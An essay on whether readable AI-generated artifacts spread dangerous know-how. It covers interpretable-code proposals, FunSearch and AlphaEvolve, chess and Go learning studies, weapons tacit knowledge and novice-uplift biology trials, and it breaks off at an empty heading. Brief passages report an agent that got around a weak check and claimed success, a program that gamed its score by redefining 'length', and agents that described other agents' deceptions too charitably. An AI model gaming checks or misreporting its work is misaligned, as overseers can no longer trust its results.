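# Transparent AI-Generated Artifacts as Information Hazards

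## Generated artifacts and information hazards

A generated artifact is a finished product of an AI system, such as a program, proof, recipe or design, that people can store and use without the system. It is transparent, or legible, if a competent person can follow how it works by reading it. Several AI researchers have proposed that developers hold back their most powerful models and release legible artifacts written by those models, since people can read a short program but so far can't read a neural network. However, someone who reads a program may also learn how to do what it does. This is harmless if the program sorts invoices, but a legible program for breaking into computers, or a legible design for something dangerous, can give readers know-how, meaning knowledge of how to produce a result rather than the result itself. Risks that come from the spread of true information are called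 information hazards.

### Releasing the program and keeping the model

*Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the proposal most plainly. It observes that people can trust some answers without trusting whoever gave them. A reader can check a mathematical proof line by line, whatever the mathematician's competence or motives. But a weaker chess player cannot confirm that a stronger player's move is good, and has to trust the player who chose it. Much of what people want from a large language model (a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to produce more text) is similarly hard to check. The post suggests asking the model for a readable program that picks moves, rather than the moves themselves, then studying the program and letting it play.

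The post's other example is medical advice. A developer who wants a model never to recommend homeopathy cannot be sure it won't, even after extensive training and testing, because nobody can test every input. The developer could instead have the model write an expert system, a program that reaches its advice through explicit rules, and then verify that no input makes the program recommend homeopathy.

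In *Constructability*, Segerie and Gédéon propose that a laboratory keep a powerful coding model in-house and release only the audited code. The model proposes changes to a plain-code system one at a time, and people and other models review them. Their prototype, which recognises one kind of flower, still relied on very small neural networks for parts such as petals and stems. It reached 76% accuracy, compared with 92% for an ordinary network of modest size.

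In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2025) proposes using the strongest networks only to discover algorithms and write them as software, and never deploying the networks themselves. In what he calls vericoding, a person writes a formal specification, an AI system writes both the code and a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program checks the proof. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), the source of his figures, reports success rates from 27% in the proof language Lean to 82% in Dafny, on tasks that mostly took under 100 lines of code. AI systems have since produced far longer machine-checked proofs.

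Some organisations already work this way on a small scale. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its coding agent, AlphaEvolve, had written a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which had run for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes one of the agent's circuit designs, which went into the silicon of Google's next AI chips. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), AI agents wrote programs, averaging 168 lines each, that turn database entries into English sentences.

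In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) had a language model write classifiers one rule at a time. An ordinary program shows the model a sample of labelled examples and asks for a single rule. The program scores that rule on all the training data, gives it a weight, and makes the examples that the rules so far fail to explain count for more in the next sample. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the rules that match a new case, without running a language model. The median number of rules ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 across conditions, few enough for a person to read. With 1,200 training examples, the error on tabular data was 22.5%, against 23.4% for an older rule-learning algorithm that worked from samples of the same size.

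It is unclear whether any of this extends to harder tasks. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that intelligent behaviour may be too messy to write as readable code. The reply was that, if so, efforts to interpret neural networks must fail on the same tasks, so the proposal is no worse off than its main rival. Another commenter doubted that a collection of hand-made rules would hold up better than a small trained network, and suggested sentiment classification (deciding whether a review is favourable) as a test. Kumar and colleagues found that model-written rules beat earlier rule and tree learners by wide margins on sentiment classification, but those baselines are not the kind of network the commenter had in mind, so the result does not resolve the doubt.

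### Why people want to read the output

A reader can check a program for a backdoor or a mistaken assumption before anyone runs it. Formal proof does part of this work but leaves gaps, because a proof covers only the properties someone specified. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of building security software with AI agents and machine-checked proofs, describes a key derivation that had its parts in the wrong order and still passed every proof obligation. The proof was correct, but nobody had specified the relevant property. The paper also describes an agent that got around a weak check and reported success.

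Legible code is also easier to repair. Segerie and Gédéon point out that when each change is made and reviewed separately, engineers can trace a fault to the change that introduced it, which they can't do with a network whose parameters all shift together in training. Google DeepMind gives similar reasons for valuing its scheduling rule, which it says engineers can easily interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

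Artifacts that people can inspect also help with accountability. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face. The investigators classified messages using simple text patterns that they had designed with AI agents. They could have had the agents classify the messages directly, but elsewhere in the inquiry agents had described other agents' reasoning and deceptions too charitably. Anyone who reruns a text pattern on the same messages gets the same result, and a critic can point to the line that is wrong.

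Carter extends the point to science in *The Legibility Problem*. A discovery becomes a therapy or a policy only by passing through laboratories, clinics and regulators, and the people there need to understand enough of it to act. Carter allows that this is a matter of degree. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for some 70 years without fully understanding how it works, though a long record of human experiments supports its use.

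### What counts as an information hazard

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Bostrom leaves aside the harm done by false information. Under this definition, an artifact such as a dangerous design is already a hazard while it sits in a locked drawer, if someone could leak it. Bostrom catalogues these risks but does not try to weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. He adds that the best response is often to do nothing.

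Four of his types apply to artifacts. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, which may be all a well-prepared developer needs even without the detail. Sometimes a demonstration that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent fact that is already public, which saves would-be wrongdoers from searching through a huge number of possible avenues. A template hazard comes from a pattern that others imitate, often without anyone spelling it out, as when one firm copies the way a rival organises its work.

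Suppose an AI system writes a short, readable program that drives a small motorised tool and opens every lock of one make. The file is a data hazard because a thief who copies it can open those locks without understanding how the program works. The weakness that the program exploits is an idea hazard because a locksmith who hears it described in one sentence could build a different tool without seeing the file. Now suppose the weakness was described decades ago in a trade manual, among a hundred others that turned out to be useless. A news story about the program would be an attention hazard because it would draw burglars to the one weakness that works, even though that weakness was already in print.

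A similar case occurred in 2003, when the computer scientist Matt Blaze wrote up a simple way to obtain the master key to most buildings that use master-keyed locks, and the *New York Times* covered it. In *Keep it secret, stupid!*, Blaze (2003) reports that angry locksmiths wrote to him, most of them complaining both that everyone already knew the method and that it was far too dangerous to publish. In Bostrom's terms, these complaints could both be right, although Blaze thought they cancelled each other out. A method that circulates as folklore among tradesmen and students can become more dangerous once a national newspaper prints a story about it. Blaze's better answer was that the trade had kept quiet for more than fifty years, while lock designs that resist the method faded from the market because customers never learned that they needed them.

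Drawing attention to an idea may have larger effects now that AI systems can do much of the searching. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on a harmless case, in which even a rumour that someone is working on an open problem can set off a massive AI effort to solve it before the original project has matured. Tao worries that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. Bostrom notes that concealment is also risky, because clumsy attempts to hide information reveal that it is valuable.

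### Results, methods and principles

Artifacts differ in how much they reveal. A result is a single thing that someone can use as it stands. A method is a procedure that produces results of a certain kind. A principle explains why the method works, and a reader who understands it can devise other methods. In the lock example, a key cut for one door is a result, the program that opens every lock of that make is a method, and the fact about the lock's construction that the program relies on is the principle. The principle may apply to other makes, and the manufacturer can also use it to work out what to change.

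Economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 prize in economics, draws a similar line between method and principle. He distinguishes prescriptive knowledge, the instructions for making something work, from propositional knowledge of why it works. According to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), Mokyr holds that inventors before the Industrial Revolution mostly knew what worked but not why, and so could not easily build on one another's work. Steam engines improved once engineers understood atmospheric pressure and vacuums. If Mokyr is right, a leaked principle should have larger effects over time than a leaked method, both good and bad. He also stresses that Britain had skilled artisans who could turn designs into products. Even a complete text may therefore leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and can hardly put into words.

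Google's scheduling rule shows how a reader gets from a method to a principle. Let *c* be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would take up, and *m* the share of its free memory. The rule gives each machine the score

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and sends the job to the machine with the highest score. The terms *c* and *m* favour machines with plenty of room. The two fractions add up to their smallest possible value, 2, exactly when *c* equals *m*, so they favour machines on which the job would use up processing capacity and memory in equal proportion. A programmer who works this out has learned something more general than the formula: let both resources run down together, because a machine with spare memory and no spare processor is no use to the next job. The same thought would guide a rule for three resources, or for loading lorries by weight and volume.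 Mathematicians drew lessons of this kind from programs by FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system.

### The argument that legibility adds risk

Put together, these pieces yield an argument against the proposal, or at least against applying it everywhere:

1. If people can check an artifact, they can understand it.
2. If they understand it, they can reuse what they have learned.
3. Some of the people who read it would misuse it.
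4. So making an artifact legible adds risk.

A recent proof has been checked, but mathematicians cannot yet understand it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper that a person could read (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified that the code proves the Riemann hypothesis. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes their statement of "full confidence" and describes mathematicians who cannot yet follow the argument. De Toffoli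 and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that a proof ought to give people insight, which a certificate of correctness does not. Tegmark had presented this gap between checking and understanding as an advantage, because 300 lines of Python are enough to check the code and the proof even if both are too long to read. By contrast, the programs from FunSearch are short and people can study them.

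Evidence on reuse comes from software and from biology and chemistry. A published software fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. In biology and chemistry, by contrast, a reader who understands a procedure still needs materials and practical skill, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is difficult to assess to what extent material barriers still limit people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI assistance. Defenders also read published artifacts, so the history of disclosed software flaws is as relevant here as the number of criminals using AI.

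The conclusion also depends on a comparison that the premises leave out. Legibility adds risk only if the same readers could do less with an opaque release (a file they can run but not read) or with a model they can reach only through a company's servers.

Let R₀ be the risk if nobody makes the artifact, R₁ the risk if it circulates in a sealed form that people can use but not read, and R₂ the risk if it circulates in readable form. R₁ − R₀ is then the risk from the artifact being available, and R₂ − R₁ is the risk from its being readable. A burglar with a sealed version of the lock-opening tool can open the same doors as one who has read the program, so most of the immediate danger to the owners of those locks is part of R₁ − R₀. Reading the program lets the burglar adapt it to another make of lock, but it also lets the manufacturer find and fix the weakness, so R₂ − R₁ can be negative.

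People easily confuse these two quantities. Some of Blaze's critics treated his report of the weakness as though it had created the weakness. Segerie and Gédéon concede that a powerful plain-code system would remain dangerous "even with transparency" if it leaked to bad actors, but this worry is mainly about the system's power and would apply to a sealed copy as well. Bostrom uses a separate term, development hazard, for harm that can follow when progress in a field gives people new capabilities, whoever they are and whether or not they have a particular enemy.

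The separation is imperfect, because anyone who sells the sealed tool also reveals that the locks can be opened. For a skilled reader, that fact may be the most valuable part of the program.

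## How readers learn a method from a readable artifact

The second premise of the argument is that people who understand an artifact can reuse what they learn from it. This is easiest to check with harmless artifacts. Mathematicians have described what they learned from AI-written programs, and researchers have measured how much professional chess and Go players improved after studying how AI systems play.

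### Why a rule teaches more than a table

A table lists the answer for each of a set of cases, while the reader can use a rule to work the answer out. One recent puzzle has solutions of both kinds. It has *m* × *m* × *m* points, each with three coordinates *i*, *j* and *k* that run from 0 to *m* − 1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, with *m* − 1 wrapping round to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. *Claude's Cycles*, by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, recounts that Knuth solved the case *m* = 3 and that his friend Filip Stappers then found separate solutions for *m* = 4 to 16, which amount to tables. In 2026 Anthropic's model Claude found a rule that works for every odd *m* above 2.

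Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, describes the rule for one of the three trips. Let *s* be the remainder that *i* + *j* + *k* leaves on division by *m*. Then:

- if *s* = 0, raise *i* when *j* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *k*;
- if *s* lies between 0 and *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = *m* − 1, and otherwise raise *j*;
- if *s* = *m* − 1, raise *k* when *i* = 0, and otherwise raise *j*.

For *m* = 101, a table of this trip needs 1,030,301 entries, one for each point, but the rule still has three lines, which a person can remember. The rule also shows that the features that matter are the sum of a point's coordinates and whether *i* or *j* is at the end of its range. The table contains the same information, but its reader would have to guess that the sum is worth computing.

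The rule covers cases that nobody has worked out, and a careful reader can see where it stops working. Every step raises the sum *s* by 1, so *s* climbs from 0 to *m* − 1 and then returns to 0. While *i* = 0, each full cycle of *s* raises *j* by *m* − 2, which is the same as lowering it by 2 because *j* wraps around at *m*. Steps of 2 reach every value only if *m* is odd, so when *m* is even, the path leaves this layer with half of its points unvisited. A reader could not learn this from a table of solutions for odd *m*.

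Within months, readers had built on Claude's rule to produce a family of methods. Knuth showed that exactly 996 of the 11,502 possible round trips for *m* = 3 extend to all odd *m*. *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*, a follow-up note on Knuth's website, gives a simpler rule in which the choice of arrow depends only on *s* and on whether *j* equals 0 or *m* − 1.

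### Reading FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch is the best-documented case of experts learning from AI-written code. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. People write the fixed frame of a program and a test that scores its output. A language model then rewrites one function inside the frame about a million times. FunSearch keeps the functions that score well and prompts the model with two of them at a time to write a better one. It favours short functions when it picks these examples, so the programs are readable partly by design.

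The researchers tried FunSearch on the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in *n* dimensions, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, such that no three points lie on a line. The function assigns each point a priority, and the frame adds points in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a line. In eight dimensions FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496, though only four of 140 runs reached that size. When the researchers read the function, they noticed that a point's priority depended on whether the same entry appeared in mirrored positions, counting from the front and from the back. That let them simplify the code by hand into an explicit description of the set.

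Reading a program helped more clearly with a related problem, which is to find roughly the factor by which the largest cap set grows with each added dimension. Mathematicians had shown that this factor is at least 2.2180. A FunSearch program raised the bound to 2.2184 by building an admissible set, which is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. The researchers then saw that the code treated the set's twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and they checked that rotating the coordinates within any group left the set unchanged. They had FunSearch look only for sets with this kind of symmetry. There are far fewer of those, so the search could reach higher dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2195 and then to 2.2202. The first program had raised the bound by 0.0004, and the search that followed from reading it added another 0.0018. The best upper bound is 2.756, so the exact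 factor is still far from known.

The last of these sets contains 237,984 vectors, and the program that generates it is a few lines long. Reading the code gave the researchers the idea of testing a particular symmetry. They might also have found the symmetry in a bare list of the vectors, since a mathematician who thinks of testing a list for symmetries can do so, but no second team worked from the list to provide a comparison.

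FunSearch also produced a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The usual rule, best fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. The new rule does this only when the item would fill the bin almost completely. Otherwise it tends to choose a bin with more room to spare, which avoids leaving gaps too small to fill. Anyone loading a van can use that idea without running the program. Although developed on small problems, the rule wasted 2.47% of bins on the largest of four standard test sets, compared with 4.94% for best fit.

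FunSearch typically evolves 10 to 20 lines of code. Its successor AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines, and how much a reader can learn from them depends on what the user asked for. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). In "generalizer mode", one of the two ways they used it, they asked for a program that solves a problem at every size, and this gave constructions that people could read. One was for Nikodym sets, which contain, for every point of a finite grid, a line through that point, except perhaps the point itself. AlphaEvolve's first attempt in three dimensions used surfaces so complicated that Deep Think, another Google AI system, had trouble analysing them. The mathematicians replaced these by hand with simpler surfaces and some probabilistic ideas. Their method improved on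 AlphaEvolve's and gave smaller sets than anyone had found before. Terence Tao, a coauthor, wrote up the proof in a separate paper.

In "search mode", AlphaEvolve writes programs that search for one good object within a time limit. Georgiev and colleagues say that these programs are not easy to interpret, but that people can still study the objects the programs find. One such object, for the arithmetic Kakeya problem, led to another paper by Terence Tao. So a reader with Tao's expertise can also learn a method from a result alone.

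### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself. Its skill lies in a neural network, so it has no readable code that explains its play. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract some of that skill and teach it to people.

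The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the internal activity of AlphaZero's network, which is the long list of numbers it computes for each position. To find one, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it considered and rejected, and looked for a small set of weights that scored the preferred line higher at every step. They then discarded most of the candidates. They kept a concept only if a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero improved on unseen positions after training on examples of it, and if patterns from AlphaZero's games described it better than patterns from human games did.

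Four grandmasters then took part in three phases. Each first solved puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's calculations. Finally they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no rule or name for what they were learning. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, identifies the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

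In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn left Black's king weak enough for White to give up a queen several moves later and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on that concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it.

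Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two.

This is thin evidence, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. With only four puzzles per concept, one easy position can look like learning. They also point out that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves. The study had no comparison group that practised on the same puzzles without AlphaZero's calculations, which would have helped to rule this out. But the scores may also understate what the players learned. According to the 2023 version, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the final puzzles and then played something else.

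Even so, the study complicates the contrast between rule and table. The players learned from a handful of well-chosen examples with worked solutions, and the researchers say the concepts are hard to put into words without oversimplifying them. What the players learned is therefore close to tacit knowledge, and an artifact may pass on such know-how without stating any rule, provided someone has picked the right examples.

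### Go players before and after the programs opened up

Professional Go players at first saw only the moves of superhuman programs, and later saw their analysis as well. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, players could study its moves but had to guess at the reasons for them. Leela Zero, a free, open-source program, came out in October 2017. For any position, it showed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each one, and the predicted continuation.

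Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used this sequence of events to ask what players learn from. They collected 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. For each move they computed

gap = *V*(position after the program's move) − *V*(position after the player's move),

where *V* is Leela Zero's estimate of the player's chance of winning. A gap of zero means that the player did as well as the program would have done. The average was 3.52 percentage points.

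The gap hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory. It fell clearly after Leela Zero's release, though almost entirely within each player's first 50 moves. For comparison, Shin and colleagues looked at players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, which lasts 18 to 24 months and left them with little access to the programs. These players' gap stayed roughly flat.

The paper concludes that people learn from an AI system's reasoning and not from its actions alone. The pattern fits that conclusion, but several other things changed at the same time. Players could practise against Leela Zero and have it analyse any position, so they were not limited to reading its output. Conscripts lost access to tournaments as well as to the software. The study also used Leela Zero to score players' moves, so a player who merely imitated it would score well. Leela Zero displayed estimates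 and sample lines of play, but nobody could read the network that produced them.

The 50-move limit matters most for judging whether the professionals learned a rule or a table. Go openings recur from game to game, so a player can memorise good replies to them. Later positions rarely repeat, and playing them well requires understanding why a move works. Shin and colleagues suggest that complexity and lack of repetition may have blocked learning in the middle game. The professionals may have learned a large table of openings and perhaps a few principles.

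*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examines 5.8 million moves played by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs arrived, professionals made better decisions and more often played moves that no human had played before, and the quality of these new moves rose. This looks more like understanding than memory, but players may have copied some of the new moves from programs.

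### Experts who skip the code

All these learners were experts with good reasons to study, and they could test an idea quickly with a scoring program or game engine, so it is unclear how far the results apply to amateurs. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, 2023), another study of Go professionals, found larger marginal gains among less skilled players, younger players, and those in countries with more exposure to AI. The study covered nearly 750,000 moves, according to *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* (Treacy, 2025). If the same pattern held for dangerous methods, legible artifacts would help mediocre attackers most. But everyone in this sample was a professional, so the finding is weak evidence about beginners.

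More recent work suggests that even experts read AI-written code only when it is short or when they need to. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The programs were often thousands of lines long, and the mathematicians judged them mostly by their scores, the objects they built and pictures of those objects. AI-written summaries were vague but helped the mathematicians decide which programs to examine more closely. Some published papers on their results. The study recorded what people looked at and did not test what they understood, but it shows that experts can make extensive use of a legible program without learning how it works.

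This habit is risky. One AlphaEvolve program raised its score by defining a new kind of list and redefining its "length". Participants described doing a lot of sanity checking, and some did go back to the code when they suspected it contained a new idea they could apply elsewhere.

Georgiev and colleagues also delegated some of the reading. AlphaEvolve produced more constructions of Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) than they wanted to check by hand. They had Deep Think derive a formula for the size of each set and compared it with computed sizes. In one case they had a third system, AlphaProof, turn the argument into a machine-checked proof. These tools failed on the four-dimensional case, so the mathematicians checked the proof themselves and found that most of the construction matched one already in the literature. People who trust the Lean proof of the Riemann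 hypothesis without following it are similarly delegating their reading, on a much larger scale.

Readers can sometimes learn little from the code. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems that work much as AlphaEvolve does. The most common edit was adjusting numerical constants. Changes to a program's structure were more likely to improve its score, but the systems made them less often. About 30% of the lines they added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical tasks, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program, with 70% more numerical constants.

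A reader can copy a constant tuned to one problem, but can't tell from it why that value works or how to choose a value for a different problem. If a program consists largely of such constants, the extra risk from making it readable, R₂ − R₁, is probably small, however much damage the program itself could do.

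## Designs that still need skill and materials

A burglar who copies the lock-opening program can use it the same evening, but a design for a physical object has no effect until somebody builds it. With chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, building has usually been harder than designing, so the premise that readers can reuse what they understand is weaker here than for software. How much weaker is disputed, and researchers have recently begun to measure it by putting novices in laboratories.

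### From an idea to a capability

Suppose a potter wants a deep red glaze. Somebody must first have the idea that such a glaze is possible. A design gives its composition, and a procedure explains how to mix, apply and fire it. The potter still needs the ingredients, a kiln and skill, as well as many test firings because the same recipe turns out differently in another kiln. The potter has a capability only once they can produce the glaze whenever they want it.

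| Link in the chain | What a document can supply | What is left to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | All of it, sometimes in a sentence | Nothing |
| Design | All of it | Judging whether it is right |
| Procedure | The steps that worked in one place | Adapting them to another place |
| Materials | A list, perhaps with substitutes | Obtaining them |
| Practised skill | Descriptions, videos, common mistakes | Practice |
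| Testing | What to measure and what counts as success | Running the tests and acting on the results |

A leaked design for a nuclear weapon doesn't supply the other things needed to build one. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis gives a list of these that he calls incomplete. It includes nuclear material, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, institutions that can manage a large construction project, and somewhere to test the device.

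### Knowledge that stays with people

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the best-known argument that documents leave out essential knowledge. They define explicit knowledge as "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols" (quoted in Physics Today), which people can store and copy. Tacit knowledge passes mainly between people who work together. MacKenzie and Spinardi use the history of nuclear programmes and designers' recollections to argue that weapons design depends on tacit knowledge.

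"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" argues that if all design work stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented, even if the drawings were still in the archives. Anyone who later wanted the weapons would have to do something close to inventing them again.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist, makes a similar case about biological weapons. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, which draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, she argues that specialised knowledge matters even more with living material, which behaves unpredictably because it reacts to handling and surroundings. Her clearest evidence is in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, which describes how a Russian institute designed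 two weapons and sent extensive protocols and samples to the factories that were to produce them. The factories failed until the original scientists came to work alongside the staff. At one factory, production took five years. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in knowledge there, but adapting the protocol to the site's equipment, staff and conditions took three additional years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

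Ouagrham-Gormley locates tacit knowledge in individuals, teams and organisations. Some of an individual's skills are unconscious, so a scientist may not know which habit makes an experiment succeed. A team has communal knowledge that no member fully possesses and that tends to disappear when the team splits up. Organisations have ways of working that help or hinder learning, and those of a covert programme usually hinder it, because people who must avoid detection can't talk freely.

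The Soviet factories are strong evidence that a full written procedure may not be enough even for trained staff. They are weaker evidence about small groups, since much of the factories' difficulty may have come from trying to produce in quantity.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The Livermore laboratory in California tested how far a few people could get in designing a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources alone. According to newly declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), two physicists with recent doctorates began the work in spring 1964. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. They could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, because the managers feared that a facial expression might reveal something.

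By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to follow. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the report, later told them the device would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

So secrecy did little to protect the design. But nobody built the device, so the experiment contradicts MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it first appears to. The project estimated that the plants for making the nuclear material would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with a staff of several hundred. A country that stole a finished design would have saved the work of two or three physicists but would still have had to pay for the plants. Frank said that most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer than a set of blueprints.

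The physicists also had two advantages that not every reader has. They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the wartime scientists did not. They were also skilled. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates and doubted that just any three physicists could have done the same. A legible design would therefore help weaker readers most, since strong ones can work it out themselves.

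Officials still treat the reading list as sensitive. When the US Department of Energy released the reports, it blacked out the bibliography, although every item was unclassified. In Bostrom's terms, the list is an attention hazard, because a reader could use it to pick out the relevant papers from thousands of public ones.

### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a company that uses AI to look for drugs, was preparing a conference talk on how others might misuse such software. In an exercise published in 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues took a program that proposes new molecules and changed its scoring to favour toxic ones. Tech Brew (2022) reports that this took a couple of tweaks and that the program was producing deadly designs in under six hours. Suuberg (2022), in *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, quotes a total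 of 40,000 candidates.

The list described each molecule's structure, meaning which atoms join to which, and predicted that each would be poisonous. It belongs under design in the table above, and even as a design it is incomplete. It did not establish whether a given molecule could exist for long outside the computer, how anyone would make it, or whether the prediction was right. The team did not try to work out how to make the molecules. A chemist with the whole list would still have to choose among thousands of untested predictions.

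The team published the idea but not the molecules. The idea is enough for a reader who already has similar software and knows how to use it. Law in Action's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Produce Better Chemical Weapons* quotes the team's worry that someone might take "what we have vaguely described to the next logical step". Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, told Scientific American that the work could be a useful springboard for policy.

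Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the danger an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical weapons. This seems right about the list of 40,000 further structures. If existing agents are deadly enough, what a poisoner lacks is materials and skill, and the list provides neither. The exercise is more worrying for what it implies about speed. Once a program can complete the design step in an afternoon, almost all the remaining protection lies in the later steps.

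### Novices in the laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring experts on written tests of laboratory problem-solving. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). These tests did not measure whether a beginner using a model could do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, a randomised trial with 153 novices. Earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks. For eight weeks the novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers supplied equipment and a stock of materials, some irrelevant, but gave no instructions beyond the goals and safety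 training. One group of 76 had internet access, while the other 77 also had the leading models of mid-2025, with their safety classifiers switched off.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The interval is very wide because only nine people succeeded. The data are compatible with AI access more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three-quarters.

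Results on smaller steps are more informative. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%), though the difference was just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant (79.7% against 62.5%). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model after the fact and estimated that AI raises success at a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for those models and users.

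Results look quite different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a scientific background and 47 with one on biology questions and computer tasks. Participants with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This ratio can't be compared directly with the one from the laboratory trial, because the people, tasks and measures all differ, but the difference is in the direction expected from the tacit-knowledge argument.

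*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates this by reexamining the trial's records on the task of assembling pieces of DNA. Participants had to choose the right pieces and method before doing any bench work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several pieces that happened to include the right ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. Much of the failure came from bad advice of a kind that Rodriguez and colleagues find 2026 models no longer give.

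This matters more for written artifacts than for chatbots, because a checked document would have given all 77 people a correct plan. If 41% of them had succeeded, the total would have been about 32 instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who found a workable plan were likely more capable than the rest, but it suggests that lack of manual skill explains only part of the result.

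### Putting skill into words

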